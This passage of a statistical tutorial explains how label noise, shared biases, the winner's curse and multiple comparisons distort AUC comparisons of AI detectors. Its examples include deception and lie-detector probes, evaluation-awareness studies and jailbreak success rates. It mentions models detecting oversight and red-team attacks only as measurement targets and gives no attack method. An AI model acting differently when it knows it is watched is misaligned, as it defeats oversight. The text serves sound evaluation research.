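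With 10% errors in each class, the multiplier is 0.8. True AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 appear as 0.78 and 0.74, so a gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.04. The number of cases needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or 1.56. A comparison that needs 274 cases per class with perfect labels therefore needs about 428. The real increase is usually somewhat larger, because mislabelled cases also make the placement values more variable.

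Both AUCs shrink towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the better model still comes out ahead on average. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with the corresponding result for training, that the scorer with the best AUC on such labels also has the best AUC on clean ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes the AUC under such errors as noisy but unbiased. This is true of the ranking but not of the AUC values, as the paper also points out.

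Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a version for labels that each flip with probability p:

Observed AUC = (1 − 2p) × A + p

The flip formula agrees with the formula above when the classes are equal in size, but it gives far too high an AUC when one class is much larger. Suppose an annotator mislabels 2% of a set with 20 deceptive and 980 honest replies. About 20 honest replies are then labelled deceptive, so about half of the labelled positives are wrong. A true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.70, whereas the flip formula gives 0.88. In such a set, an evaluator should check the labelled positives first.

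An evaluator who knows the label error rates in the two classes, a and b, can divide the observed AUC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − a − b to get the true AUC's distance from 0.5. This adds no precision, because the division enlarges the standard error by the same factor. The evaluator can also use the formula to check assumptions about the errors. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect scorer would have an observed AUC of 0.90 on average. If a scorer does much better than that, either the estimated error rates are too high or the errors are related to its scores.

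### Errors that one model shares

Labelling errors can reverse a ranking when the labeller and one of the models share a bias. Suppose an AI judge labels the ten replies that models A and B scored, and both the judge and model B treat hedged wording as a sign of deception. The judge labels the third deceptive reply honest because the lie is worded confidently, and it labels the first honest reply deceptive because that reply is full of hedges. The other eight labels are correct.

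| Labels | Model A's AUC | Model B's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| The judge's | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Model A has the lower AUC because it scored the confident lie 0.7 and the hedged reply only 0.6. Model B scored them 0.5 and 0.65, which agrees with the judge's mistakes. If the judge made errors at the same rate but they were unrelated to the scores, the AUCs would fall on average to about 0.73 for model A and 0.68 for model B.

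A larger test set makes this worse. If the evaluator collects more replies in the same proportions and the judge keeps making the same mistakes, DeLong's paired test gives:

| Replies per class | Model B's apparent lead | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 3.0 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 6.7 |

Model B's true lead is −0.08 in every row, so it is the worse model. The interval still contains −0.08 with five replies per class but excludes it with 50. At 50, Model B wrongly comes out ahead, with high significance.

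Santilli and colleagues found this effect with answer length. They tested eight methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty about its answers, on four models and four question sets, and changed only the automatic method that labelled answers correct or incorrect. One labeller, a version of ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer and tends to label long answers incorrect. Several of the uncertainty methods also rate long answers as less certain, partly because the probability of a whole answer falls with each added word.

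The number of words in an answer looked like a competitive error detector under the overlap-based labels, but it came last when an AI judge supplied the labels. Santilli and colleagues also had four people check each of 450 answers, and the AI judges' labels agreed best with those people's judgements. But Santilli and colleagues warn that a model used as both judge and scorer is likely to receive credit for its own mistakes.

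Exact matching against a list of options avoids most of this problem. However, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that a grader marks any answer it cannot match to an option as wrong. If long answers are harder to match, length again affects both the labels and the scores.

Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing the labeller that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared how methods ranked under an average of several AI judges with how they ranked under whichever labeller suited each method best. One method, which uses the least likely word in an answer, reached the top three on 12.5% of datasets under the average and 50% under its most favourable labeller. Choosing the labeller this way helped 13 of the 14 methods.

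### How accurate automatic labels are

In Mittal and Mittal's November 2026 audit, four hallucination detectors had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.89 on trivia questions but performed almost at chance on TruthfulQA. Two language models each answered 200 questions. An automatic labeller judged whether each answer was correct by comparing its words with the multiple-choice options.

| Model | Token margin | Lexical baseline | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT-NLI |
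|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.513 | 0.590 |
| Qwen | 0.564 | 0.572 | 0.514 | 0.567 |

Seven of the eight confidence intervals include 0.5. Mittal and Mittal attribute this to labelling errors. The labeller marked 62.0% of Llama's answers and 59.5% of Qwen's as correct, but published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%, so they conclude that it marked roughly half of the wrong answers as correct.

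The labels are unreliable, but they may not fully explain the low AUCs in the audit. If the true accuracy were 30% and the labeller accepted every correct answer, about half of the answers it marked correct would be wrong. If those errors were unrelated to the scores, true AUCs of 0.69 to 0.89 would be measured as about 0.60 to 0.70, which is still higher than the AUCs in the audit. Lower true accuracy or errors related to the scores could explain the remaining difference.

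The detectors may also work less well on TruthfulQA because its questions target common misconceptions. A model that has firmly learned a misconception will repeat the same wrong answer, which a consistency-based detector cannot catch. Mittal and Mittal have not yet relabelled the answers, so their evidence does not fully support their description of the problem as "a labeler failure, not a detector failure".

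The sample size would not have revealed the problem with the labels. The labeller marked about 120 answers per model as correct, compared with five and 12 on the trivia questions, so most of the intervals were narrower than on the trivia questions, which had better labels.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much labelling accuracy varies across red-team attacks. They ran 25 types of attack from Garak, an open-source security scanner, against three language models and collected about 23,000 responses. They then labelled each response twice for whether the attack had succeeded, once with Garak's own evaluators, most of which match keywords or patterns, and once with an AI judge based on Grok-4.1. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses for 22 of the 25 attack types, and on more than half of responses for six.

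For those 22 types, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference. Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89%, with large differences between attacks:

| Attack type | Garak's evaluator | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |

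These percentages measure agreement with another AI model, used as the reference. One researcher labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the reference on 93%. That is reassuring, but the 200 responses include only a handful for each attack type. The Grok judge and the reference may also share mistakes that a keyword rule would not make.

If safety classifiers were tested against such labels, with balanced classes and label errors that were equally common in both classes and unrelated to the scores, 72% accuracy would shrink AUC gaps to 44% of their true size. Detecting a gap would then take about five times as many cases. At 89% accuracy, it would take 1.6 times as many. But errors concentrated in certain attack types are probably related to the scores. For instance, if a classifier gives high scores to everything about malware, errors in the malware labels will raise or lower its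 measured AUC depending on which way the labels are wrong.

### Safety labels that follow the image file

A label can also be easy to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks of situational safety, which test whether a model can tell from a picture that a request is dangerous. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph trains is harmless if the photographer is above a rail yard but dangerous if they are on the track.

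In MSSBench chat, a benchmark of 1,200 cases, a rule that called every image longer than 640 pixels unsafe agreed with 82.3% of the labels. The safe images came from a standard photograph collection and the unsafe ones from web searches, which tended to return larger files. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4% agreement.

Barrios and Barrios then selected 88 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes on which the size rule does no better than chance. The AUC ranking of 14 open-weight models changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between the old and new rankings. Some of that change is sampling error, since an AUC of 0.80 from 88 cases per class has a standard error of about 0.03. But sampling error is too small to explain the largest change, in which Qwen3.5-0.8B rose from 0.658 to 0.826 and from 13th place to fifth. Its AUC also rose to 0.754 when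 Barrios and Barrios padded all 1,200 images to the same size, so the file format had probably been lowering its score.

Barrios and Barrios also checked some labels by hand. One annotator, who did not know the official labels, looked at 20 situations labelled unsafe in the benchmark because they are offensive, and judged only four dangerous (Wilson interval 8% to 42%). Barrios and Barrios rightly call the check too small to estimate label noise, and the annotator may have a narrower idea of danger than the one behind the benchmark's labels. Leaving out the whole category hardly changed their main measure, which compares how well models rank scenes with how well they label them. They argue that random label swaps could only have shrunk this measure, but acknowledge that the argument does not cover errors that depend on the score.

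### Using a limited expert budget

A random sample is the safest use of a small relabelling budget, because it allows the error rates to be estimated. If an expert relabels 50 labelled positives and 50 labelled negatives and finds five errors in each group, the estimated error rates are 10%, with Wilson intervals from 4% to 21%. The evaluator can then check whether each model gives the mislabelled cases unusual scores. If the original classes are equal in size, the 100 relabelled cases also form a small test set with expert labels. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between the models' AUC estimates, such a set can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.08 or more.

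Rechecking labels only where the two models disagree can still leave the AUC gap wrong, even though the gap depends only on pairs that the models rank differently. In the ten-reply example, the models disagree most about the confident lie, which is third in model A's ranking and sixth in model B's. Correcting that one label changes the AUCs to 0.96 for model A and 0.92 for model B, which puts model A ahead again. But the gap is half its true size and both AUCs are much too high, because the hedged honest reply is still labelled deceptive and both models give it a high score.

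Relabelling only the cases where a model contradicts the label biases the results. Suppose a detector is right about 80% of replies and the labels about 90%, with independent errors. The detector agrees with the labels 74% of the time. If an expert settles every disagreement correctly, the detector's measured accuracy rises to 82%, above the true value, because nobody checks the 2% of replies on which the detector and the label are both wrong. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect reference tests, reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. An evaluator who relabels disagreements should also relabel a random sample of the remaining cases, weight the results by how likely each case was to be chosen, and hide the models' scores from the expert.

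Two models can make the same yes/no decisions but rank cases differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studied a related measure that depends on the order of a model's confidence scores. Models with identical predictions could still need labels to separate them, because they ranked the same errors differently. With pretrained image classifiers, identifying the exact winner took 68% to 91% of the 10,000 possible labels. Finding the exact winner is a stricter goal than a significance test, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen labels will rarely settle a close comparison for certain.

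Having several people label each case reduces independent mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But single labels are the better choice when only 600 labels can be collected and there are plenty of unlabelled replies. The squared multiplier makes 600 cases with one label each equivalent to about 384 perfectly labelled ones, and 200 cases with three labels each equivalent to about 178. Extra labellers make more sense when cases are scarce, as confirmed examples of deception usually are.

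Majority voting does little to correct mistakes that judges share. Erez and colleagues combined three AI judges whose accuracies were about 85%, 82% and 89%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been about 94% accurate, but it was only 88% accurate, slightly below the best single judge. Replacing the worst evaluators was more effective. Switching a few attack types to the Grok judge raised the scanner's overall accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan.

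The easiest option is to publish the ranking under every reasonable set of labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate a separate AUC for each of several AI judges and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of their performance estimates could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. The separate AUCs are worth reporting too, because an average can hide the fact that the ranking reverses under some judges. A ranking that holds under all the judges is more credible, although judges that share a bias can still produce the same wrong order.

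### Validity comes before sample size

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many red-team comparisons of attack success rates would fail even without sampling error. They consider a comparison meaningful when the quantities being compared are comparable in principle, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates are valid estimates of those quantities.

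One published comparison does not meet the first condition. It reported an 89% success rate for a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older one, GCG. Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one, while GCG generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time. Testing more requests would have made both success rates more precise, but they would still have measured different things.

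The second condition fails when the test prompts or the judge are poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from another study and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They also constructed an example in which a judge makes two equally safe systems look different. Both systems give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It catches 90% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The measured rates of harmful replies are therefore 60% and 46%. This false difference has a z of about 2 with 100 prompts per system and 6.3 with 1,000.

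The same problem affects AUCs when each model produces its own replies. Suppose a safety classifier has a true AUC of 0.85 on the replies of two models, but the combined error rate a + b is 0.1 for one model's labels and 0.3 for the other's. The observed AUCs are then 0.815 and 0.745. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack method.

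Chouldechova and colleagues consider conceptual coherence necessary for any meaningful comparison. A biased judge is unlikely to reverse an AUC gap of 0.30, but it can easily create one of 0.03. With 250 cases per class, an AUC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.8 between the estimates, the standard error of the gap is about 0.013. If the labels could plausibly favour one model by 0.03, the evaluator will learn more from checking labels than from collecting more cases.

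## Ranking many models and reporting the result

A ranking can put the wrong model first even when every label is correct. Each model's AUC is right on average, but the highest AUC in a table is usually too high, because a model is more likely to rank first if the test cases happened to suit it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose ten models all have a true AUC of 0.80 and an evaluator tests them on the same 50 positives and 50 negatives. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.045, and the correlation r between any two estimates is 0.5. Half of the error variance is therefore shared by all ten models and does not affect their order. The other half is independent for each model, with a standard deviation of 0.045 × √0.5 = 0.032. The largest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader's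 AUC will on average be about 0.049 too high.

If ten models have the same true AUC, sampling error will make the top-ranked model's measured AUC too high and the bottom-ranked model's too low by the same amount, so the table typically spans about 0.10. A paired test between those two models, with the usual threshold of 1.96, would find a significant difference in 63% of such tables.

The general formula is

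Expected excess of the top AUC = c × SE × √(1 − r)

where c is the average maximum of as many standard normal values as there are models. With a standard error of 0.045, the excess is:

| Equally good models | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The excess is smaller when the models differ in true AUC, because clearly worse models have little chance of coming first. It can still be large in a big contest with few positives. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* simulated 1,000 independent classifiers with a true AUC of 0.90 on its test set of 3,000 cases, 51 of them positive, and the best scored 0.956 on average. The winner of the real melanoma contest scored 0.949. A correction that pulls all the contest's scores towards a common value puts the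 best true AUC at about 0.90. This estimate is probably too low, because the correction treats the entries as independent, but many used similar models and the same training images.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the excess from the data. It draws a random sample of the test tasks, with replacement, and ranks all the models on it. For each rank, it measures how far the model's score on the sample exceeds that model's score on the full set. It then averages this difference over thousands of draws and scales the result to the size of the full set. Each draw is smaller than the full set (268 tasks out of 500, for example), because in a full-size draw, chance gaps between equally good models would look like real ones.

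On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering with 500 tasks and 173 entries, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The leader's average score differed between the halves by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. These are average task scores; an evaluator could adapt the method to AUCs by drawing fewer positives and fewer negatives, but they did not test that.

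The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of cases and report its AUC on another. With only a few dozen positives, this loses substantial precision, because halving the set raises the standard error by about 40%. As an alternative, *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) offers confidence bounds that account for choosing among several finalists on a single evaluation set.

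### Correcting for 666 comparisons

Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models for evaluation awareness on 500 chat transcripts, counting the "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes of a Qwen3 model as separate entries. Models with up to two billion parameters were close to chance, and the best entry had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators in an earlier study. If all the entries were equally good, testing each of the 37 × 36/2 = 666 pairs separately at the 5% level would still produce about 33 falsely significant differences.

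Nayan and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for this. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for every pair and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest a limit of i/666 × 0.05.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own limit.
4. Declare that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value significant.

An invented example with four models, and therefore six pairs, shows the effect:

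| Position | p-value | Limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.017 | yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.025 | yes |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.033 | no |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.042 | no |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.050 | no |

The second p-value is above its limit but is still significant, because the third is below its limit. Without a correction, four pairs would be significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/6, would leave only the first pair significant.

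In the 37-model study, 381 of the 666 pairs passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. If Nayan and colleagues used the usual 5% level, the p-value cutoff was 381/666 × 0.05 = 0.029, so a pair needed a z of about 2.19. Bonferroni would have required 3.96, because it keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg instead keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%, which allows about 19 among 381. This guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but pairs that share a model are dependent in more complicated ways, so the 5% is only approximate here.

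The total of 381 significant pairs is little help in ranking the best models. Many of those pairs must combine a strong model with one near chance, while the leaders' AUCs differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. Nayan and colleagues decline to rank the leaders. They draw their main conclusion from larger gaps, the AUC increases of 0.05 to 0.17 from instruction tuning within a model family.

### Checking one gap from the published numbers

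A reader can test the gap between two models' AUCs without the individual scores. In the 37-model study, Qwen3-14B in non-thinking mode had an AUC of 0.714 and Gemma2-27B-Instruct had 0.693. The Hanley-McNeil formula requires the size of each class, but Nayan and colleagues give only the total of 500, so this calculation assumes 250 evaluation and 250 deployment transcripts.

The two standard errors are then 0.0229 and 0.0234. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.0232 and z is 0.021/0.0232, or about 0.9. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.02 to 0.07. To find how high r would have to be for significance, the reader can rearrange the formula for a paired gap:

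r needed = [SE_A² + SE_B² − (gap/1.96)²] / (2 × SE_A × SE_B)

For this pair the answer is 0.89. The same calculation for other entries, each against the leader's 0.714, gives:

| Compared with the leader | AUC | z if r = 0.5 | z if r = 0.8 | r needed for z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 0.701 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-27B-Instruct | 0.693 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.682 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
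| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 2.9 | 4.6 | significant even at 0 |

Two modes of the same model might well have an r above 0.9, so the first row is the hardest to judge from outside. If r were 0.8, Qwen3-8B would have a z of 2.17, which would pass an uncorrected test but just miss the corrected threshold of 2.19.

The assumption of equal classes is probably not exactly right. In a separate experiment on 500 transcripts of this kind, Nayan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 78.7% of the evaluation transcripts as evaluations. No whole number out of 250 gives 78.7%, so either the classes are unequal or some replies were not counted. The conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption. With 150 transcripts in one class and 350 in the other, and the larger of the two possible Hanley-McNeil errors, z falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the r needed rises to 0.92.

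The procedure works for any published table that gives AUCs and a number of cases:

1. Find the class sizes. If only the total is available, assume equal classes, say so, and repeat the calculation with an unequal split.
2. Calculate both standard errors with the Hanley-McNeil formula.
3. Calculate z with r at 0.5 and 0.8 if the models scored the same cases, or at 0 if they did not.
4. Calculate the r needed for significance and judge whether two such models could plausibly be that similar.
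5. Raise the threshold above 1.96 if the pair stood out among many.

Related cases usually make the true z lower than this calculation suggests, so a gap too small to pass this check is very unlikely to be well established. A gap that does pass is worth checking with a proper paired test.

### The best of many layers

The winner's curse also affects results for a single model. Researchers often train a probe on every layer of a model and report the best result. Nayan and colleagues did this for 36 model variants on questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight. The highest AUC among the 1,107 layers they tried was 0.860, at layer 6 of Llama3.2-1B-Instruct. The average over that model's 15 layers was 0.556.

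Neither the maximum nor the average across layers is a good estimate of how the probe would do on new questions. The maximum is too high because it was selected as the best result, and the average includes layers that may carry no signal. The difference of 0.30 between them is too large to be due to chance alone, unless the test set was very small. With 50 questions per class and 15 equally useless layers, the best layer's expected AUC would be only about 0.60.

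Nayan and colleagues also ran probes for ten Gemma models on a second data set, whose prompts separate the format of a test from its purpose. The best layer stayed the same for only two of the ten models. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, it moved from layer 16 to layer 47. Rewording the original questions moved the best layer by at most two layers, but this is weaker evidence of stability because the reworded versions keep the same underlying questions and probably many of the same chance errors.

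Very uneven results across neighbouring layers are another warning sign. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.62, 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72 for layers 11 to 15 of Gemma 3-4B, and uses the peaks to choose where to intervene. Adjacent layers usually hold similar information, so a robust signal should appear in several consecutive layers.

Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias, because the test cases don't influence the choice. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers of their model by cross-validation on the training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUC before using the evaluation sets. Without separate data, the evaluator can divide the test set into parts, choose the best layer for each part using only the others, and average the results. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) does this with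 three parts and reports that taking the peak instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

The bias can be much larger. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied models of brain recordings and chose each layer twice, using validation data and then test data. Choosing on the test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 cases, it also made an intermediate layer look better than the model's final layer when the validation choice led to the opposite conclusion. They recommend publishing the results for every layer along with the chosen one.

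Selecting on separate data does not guarantee a good choice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the general validation procedure picked layer 4 of Llama 3.3 70B for one probe, which had an AUC of 0.645 on one evaluation set. Layer 22, chosen with role-play data, reached 0.862. The 0.645 is a valid estimate for a poorly chosen layer, and the remedy is validation data that better resembles the intended use. The same rules apply to prompts, judge models and training checkpoints, since each gives the evaluator another set of results to choose from.

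### Intervals for all pairs

For a small number of models, an evaluator can publish simultaneous intervals for every gap, which are wide enough that all of them contain the true gaps in 95% of studies. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would replace the multiplier 1.96 with 3.26. Because the 45 gaps come from only ten AUCs, a multiplier of 3.16 is enough if all pairs have the same correlation. In the earlier example, with a standard error of 0.045 and r = 0.5, using 3.16 raises the smallest significant gap from 0.09 to 0.14.

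Yue (2011), in *Nonparametric Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons*, points out that DeLong's version of these intervals is symmetric around the gap, which suits large samples but is doubtful in small ones. Yue's alternative starts from a separate interval for each AUC, such as the logit interval, and combines their limits. If l and u are the lower and upper limits for each model, the limits for the gap are

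Lower = (A − B) − √[(A − l_A)² + (u_B − B)² − 2r(A − l_A)(u_B − B)]

Upper = (A − B) + √[(u_A − A)² + (B − l_B)² − 2r(u_A − A)(B − l_B)]

For models A and B in the ten-reply example, this gives an interval from −0.21 to 0.43, compared with −0.10 to 0.26 from DeLong's method. With more than two models, the evaluator uses the larger multiplier to calculate the separate limits.

Sometimes the aim is to find every model that is good enough, regardless of their order. Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015), in *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, test each AUC against a minimum fixed in advance. Their example has four measurements on 26 patients with cystic fibrosis and 41 people without it. Because all four measurements come from the same people, their errors are correlated, and Bonferroni would be stricter than necessary. Zapf and colleagues instead use the correlations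 to set the multiplier, with a resampling method for small samples. A company choosing among several deception monitors could do the same, with one test per monitor instead of one per pair.

### Intervals for ranks

A rank interval gives the range of places a model could truly occupy. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build it by counting significant differences:

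Best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

Worst possible rank = number of models − number of models significantly worse

If a model is one of ten, and two of the others are significantly better and three significantly worse, its rank is between 3 and 7. Each pair can be compared with DeLong's paired test, with a correction for multiple comparisons.

The correction can cover only the comparisons that involve one model, or all comparisons in the table. Covering one model's comparisons gives a valid rank interval if that model was chosen in advance. A reader who looks up the interval of the top-ranked model has chosen it because of the ranking, so the correction must cover all comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this works: if every interval for a gap between two models contains the true gap, every ordering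 based on those intervals is correct, so all the rank intervals are correct at once.

Bootstrap rank intervals are easier to produce. They come from ranking the models on every resample and taking the middle 95% of each model's ranks. These intervals work badly when models are equally good. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, they contained the true ranks 66% of the time when there were ties and 98% when there were none, while the counting method reached at least 98% in both cases. With ties, a model's true rank is itself a range, such as 1 to 10 for ten equal models, and the interval has to contain all of it. The ordinary bootstrap reproduces the observed gaps even when they are due to chance, so a model that leads by luck stays near the top in most resamples.

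With enough cases, the opposite problem appears, and every tiny gap becomes significant. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When they counted each answer to each wording of a question as a separate case, they had 570,000 cases and could give every model a single rank. When they used the 57 subjects as the cases, to see what would hold for new subjects, the intervals widened and three models could each have been fourth. They also suggest counting one model as better only if its lead significantly exceeds an indifference margin, which is similar to the equivalence margin for two models.

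### When to use tiers

If the rank intervals of neighbouring models overlap, numbered places suggest more precision than the data support, and the evaluator can group the models into tiers instead. Xu and colleagues start the first tier with the top model and go down the table, adding each model as long as the rank intervals of all models in the tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the first tier contains 13 of the 173 entries with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals. On a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, 19 of 81 models share the first tier.

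A tier is a group of models that the test could not put in order, but those models may still differ. The boundaries between tiers are also partly arbitrary, because the last model in one tier may not differ significantly from the first model in the next.

The AUCs that Nayan and colleagues report for nine of the open models in the 37-model study are enough to form a rough first tier. With equal class sizes and the corrected threshold of 2.19, the leader is indistinguishable from the next three models if r is 0.8 and from the next six if r is 0.5, so publishing r would show which of these tiers is correct.

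Numbered ranks are reasonable when the intervals are narrow and mostly don't overlap, which will be rare with a few dozen cases per class. For example, the reported reversal in the ranking of four hallucination detectors depended on gaps of 0.005 between neighbouring detectors.

### What to print

Ian Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Arawjo also complains that AI companies often plot error bars of one standard error on either side of the score, sometimes without a label. These bars have only about 68% coverage, but readers tend to assume they are nearly certain to contain the true score. Labelled 95% intervals avoid this misreading.

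For an AUC comparison on a small test set, a report should print:

- The number of positives and the number of negatives.
- The number of independent scenarios or prompts, and how many cases came from each.
- Who or what assigned the labels, how often a second labeller agreed, and whether any of the models being ranked helped to label.
- The method behind each interval, its confidence level, and whether it describes the choice of cases or variation between runs.
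- The gap between the models with its own paired interval, and r if possible.
- How many models, layers, prompts and judges the team tried, including those it left out of the table, how it chose among them and on which data.
- Each case's label, scenario number and score from every model, where the team can release them.

The last item is the most useful because an outside reader can calculate most of the others from it. It rarely requires publishing dangerous material, since a file of labels, scenario numbers and scores contains no prompts or replies. That file is enough to run DeLong's test, a cluster bootstrap or a comparison of every pair of models with a correction for multiple testing.
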